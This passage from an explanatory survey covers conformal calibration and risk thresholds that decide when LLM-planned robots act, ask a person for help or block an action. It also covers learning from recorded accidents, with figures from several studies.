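The plans met their targets. In the kitchen, the share of tasks completed was nine percentage points below target because the robot could not always carry out a correct plan. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with, but it still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials.

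The main limitation for safety is that the guarantee counts all failures equally. If 5% of requests in a home involve a hazard, a robot could mishandle every one of them and still meet an 85% target. If the model were confidently wrong, the robot would also make these mistakes without asking for help. For example, if the model gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, the bowl would be the only option left in the set. Calibration can reveal such an error, which asking the model repeatedly cannot, but only if the calibration scenarios contain similar hazards.

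### Fewer questions and weaker assumptions

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to produce smaller sets of possible actions. Before training, every set contained all six actions, so the robot met its target by asking at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans cut the rate of questions to 12.7% in a gridworld with a 95% target, and adding a penalty for unnecessary options cut it to 9.7%. In 80 scenarios with new objects and a different grid, the model trained with the penalty asked at 6% of steps and got 98.1% of plans right. The guarantee doesn't cover such a change, and the tasks were of the same four types, so the model might do worse after a larger change.

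*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can always carry out its plan. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, a learned model predicts what each would do, and a VLM describes the outcomes in words. Another VLM then chooses among the descriptions or answers "none of the above". If the conformal set contains one outcome, the robot acts, and if it contains several, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movement and learns from the correction. On a real arm, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 points over an uncalibrated version, or three more successes in 20 trials.

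Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after the robot has learned from corrections, because its movements have changed. Any robot that learns by trial and error has the same problem, since each improvement to its policy leads it into different situations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and test cases could be swapped without changing the statistics, is less likely to hold in sequential tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses changed conditions for VLA models. It trains a detector to predict failure from the policy's internal state and sets the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, but it doesn't update the policy.

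### How cautious should the threshold be?

A designer who knows the cost of each error can work out when to block an action. If $p$ is the probability of harm, blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{missed hazard}}}$$

Suppose the robot's penalty is 1,000 for a wet laptop and 5 for a needless detour. It should then take the detour whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5%. Even the mistaken estimate of 1% in the spill example is above this threshold, so the robot would still keep the cup away from the keyboard. If the robot can also ask a person, with a penalty of 1 per question, it should cross without asking below 0.1%, take the detour without asking above 80%, and ask in between. With such a wide range, the robot would ask constantly, and people who answer too many questions may stop reading them carefully.

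A threshold of 0.5% also requires the robot to distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 2%, and language models' stated probabilities are too unreliable for that. Conformal prediction is another way to set the threshold, and it needs only examples of harm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it for a robot that might spill a bottle. A learned model predicts the chance of a spill for each short sequence of movements, and the researchers calibrate the threshold on sequences that caused spills. A backup controller takes over when the prediction is above the threshold. If new spills resemble the recorded ones, the robot accepts at most a share $\alpha$ of the movements that would cause a spill. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies the same idea to rewording a robot's instructions and calibrates on cases where the new wording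 made the robot do worse.

This guarantee directly limits missed hazards, whereas KnowNo's limits failures of every kind. But limiting missed hazards to a fraction $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ recorded accidents, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by blocking every movement. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a designer has to measure separately how many safe movements the threshold blocks.

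### Remembering accidents

A robot can at least avoid repeating an accident. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a robot that plans with a language model and has two kinds of memory. An episodic memory stores each safety violation with the command, the scene, the harm and the time. A semantic memory stores general rules drawn from repeated violations, such as blocking a push when the object is fragile. Before the robot acts, a program compares the new command and scene with both memories. In one case, the program matched "push glass vase" to an earlier breakage and blocked the command, and the planner chose to drive around the vase instead.

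| Method | Safe (%) | Task success (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 52 | 98 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 78 | 89 | 11 |
| Memory of violations | 94 | 97 | 3 |

Zhao and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They used only 50 scenarios, so a safety rate of 94% means three unsafe outcomes. The true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The result also depends on how closely the ten violations initially in the memory resembled the test scenarios. If those violations all involved fragile objects, for example, they would not help the robot learn to keep water away from a laptop.

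The episodic memory also makes the hot stove effect more likely, because one violation is enough to block similar commands. It records accidents but not safe attempts, so the robot has the number of accidents ($k$ in the Beta formula) without the number of attempts ($n$), and cannot tell a risky action from an unlucky one. Recording safe attempts too would help only with actions the robot still takes.

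The robot needs a safe way to test warnings like the one against carrying water over a laptop. The chance of ruining the laptop is the chance of a spill multiplied by the chance that a spill ruins it. The robot can estimate the first by carrying the cup over a bare desk or a tray, with no laptop nearby, and take only the second from the language model. If it makes 500 such trips without a spill, it has good evidence that its grip is steady, without having risked a laptop.
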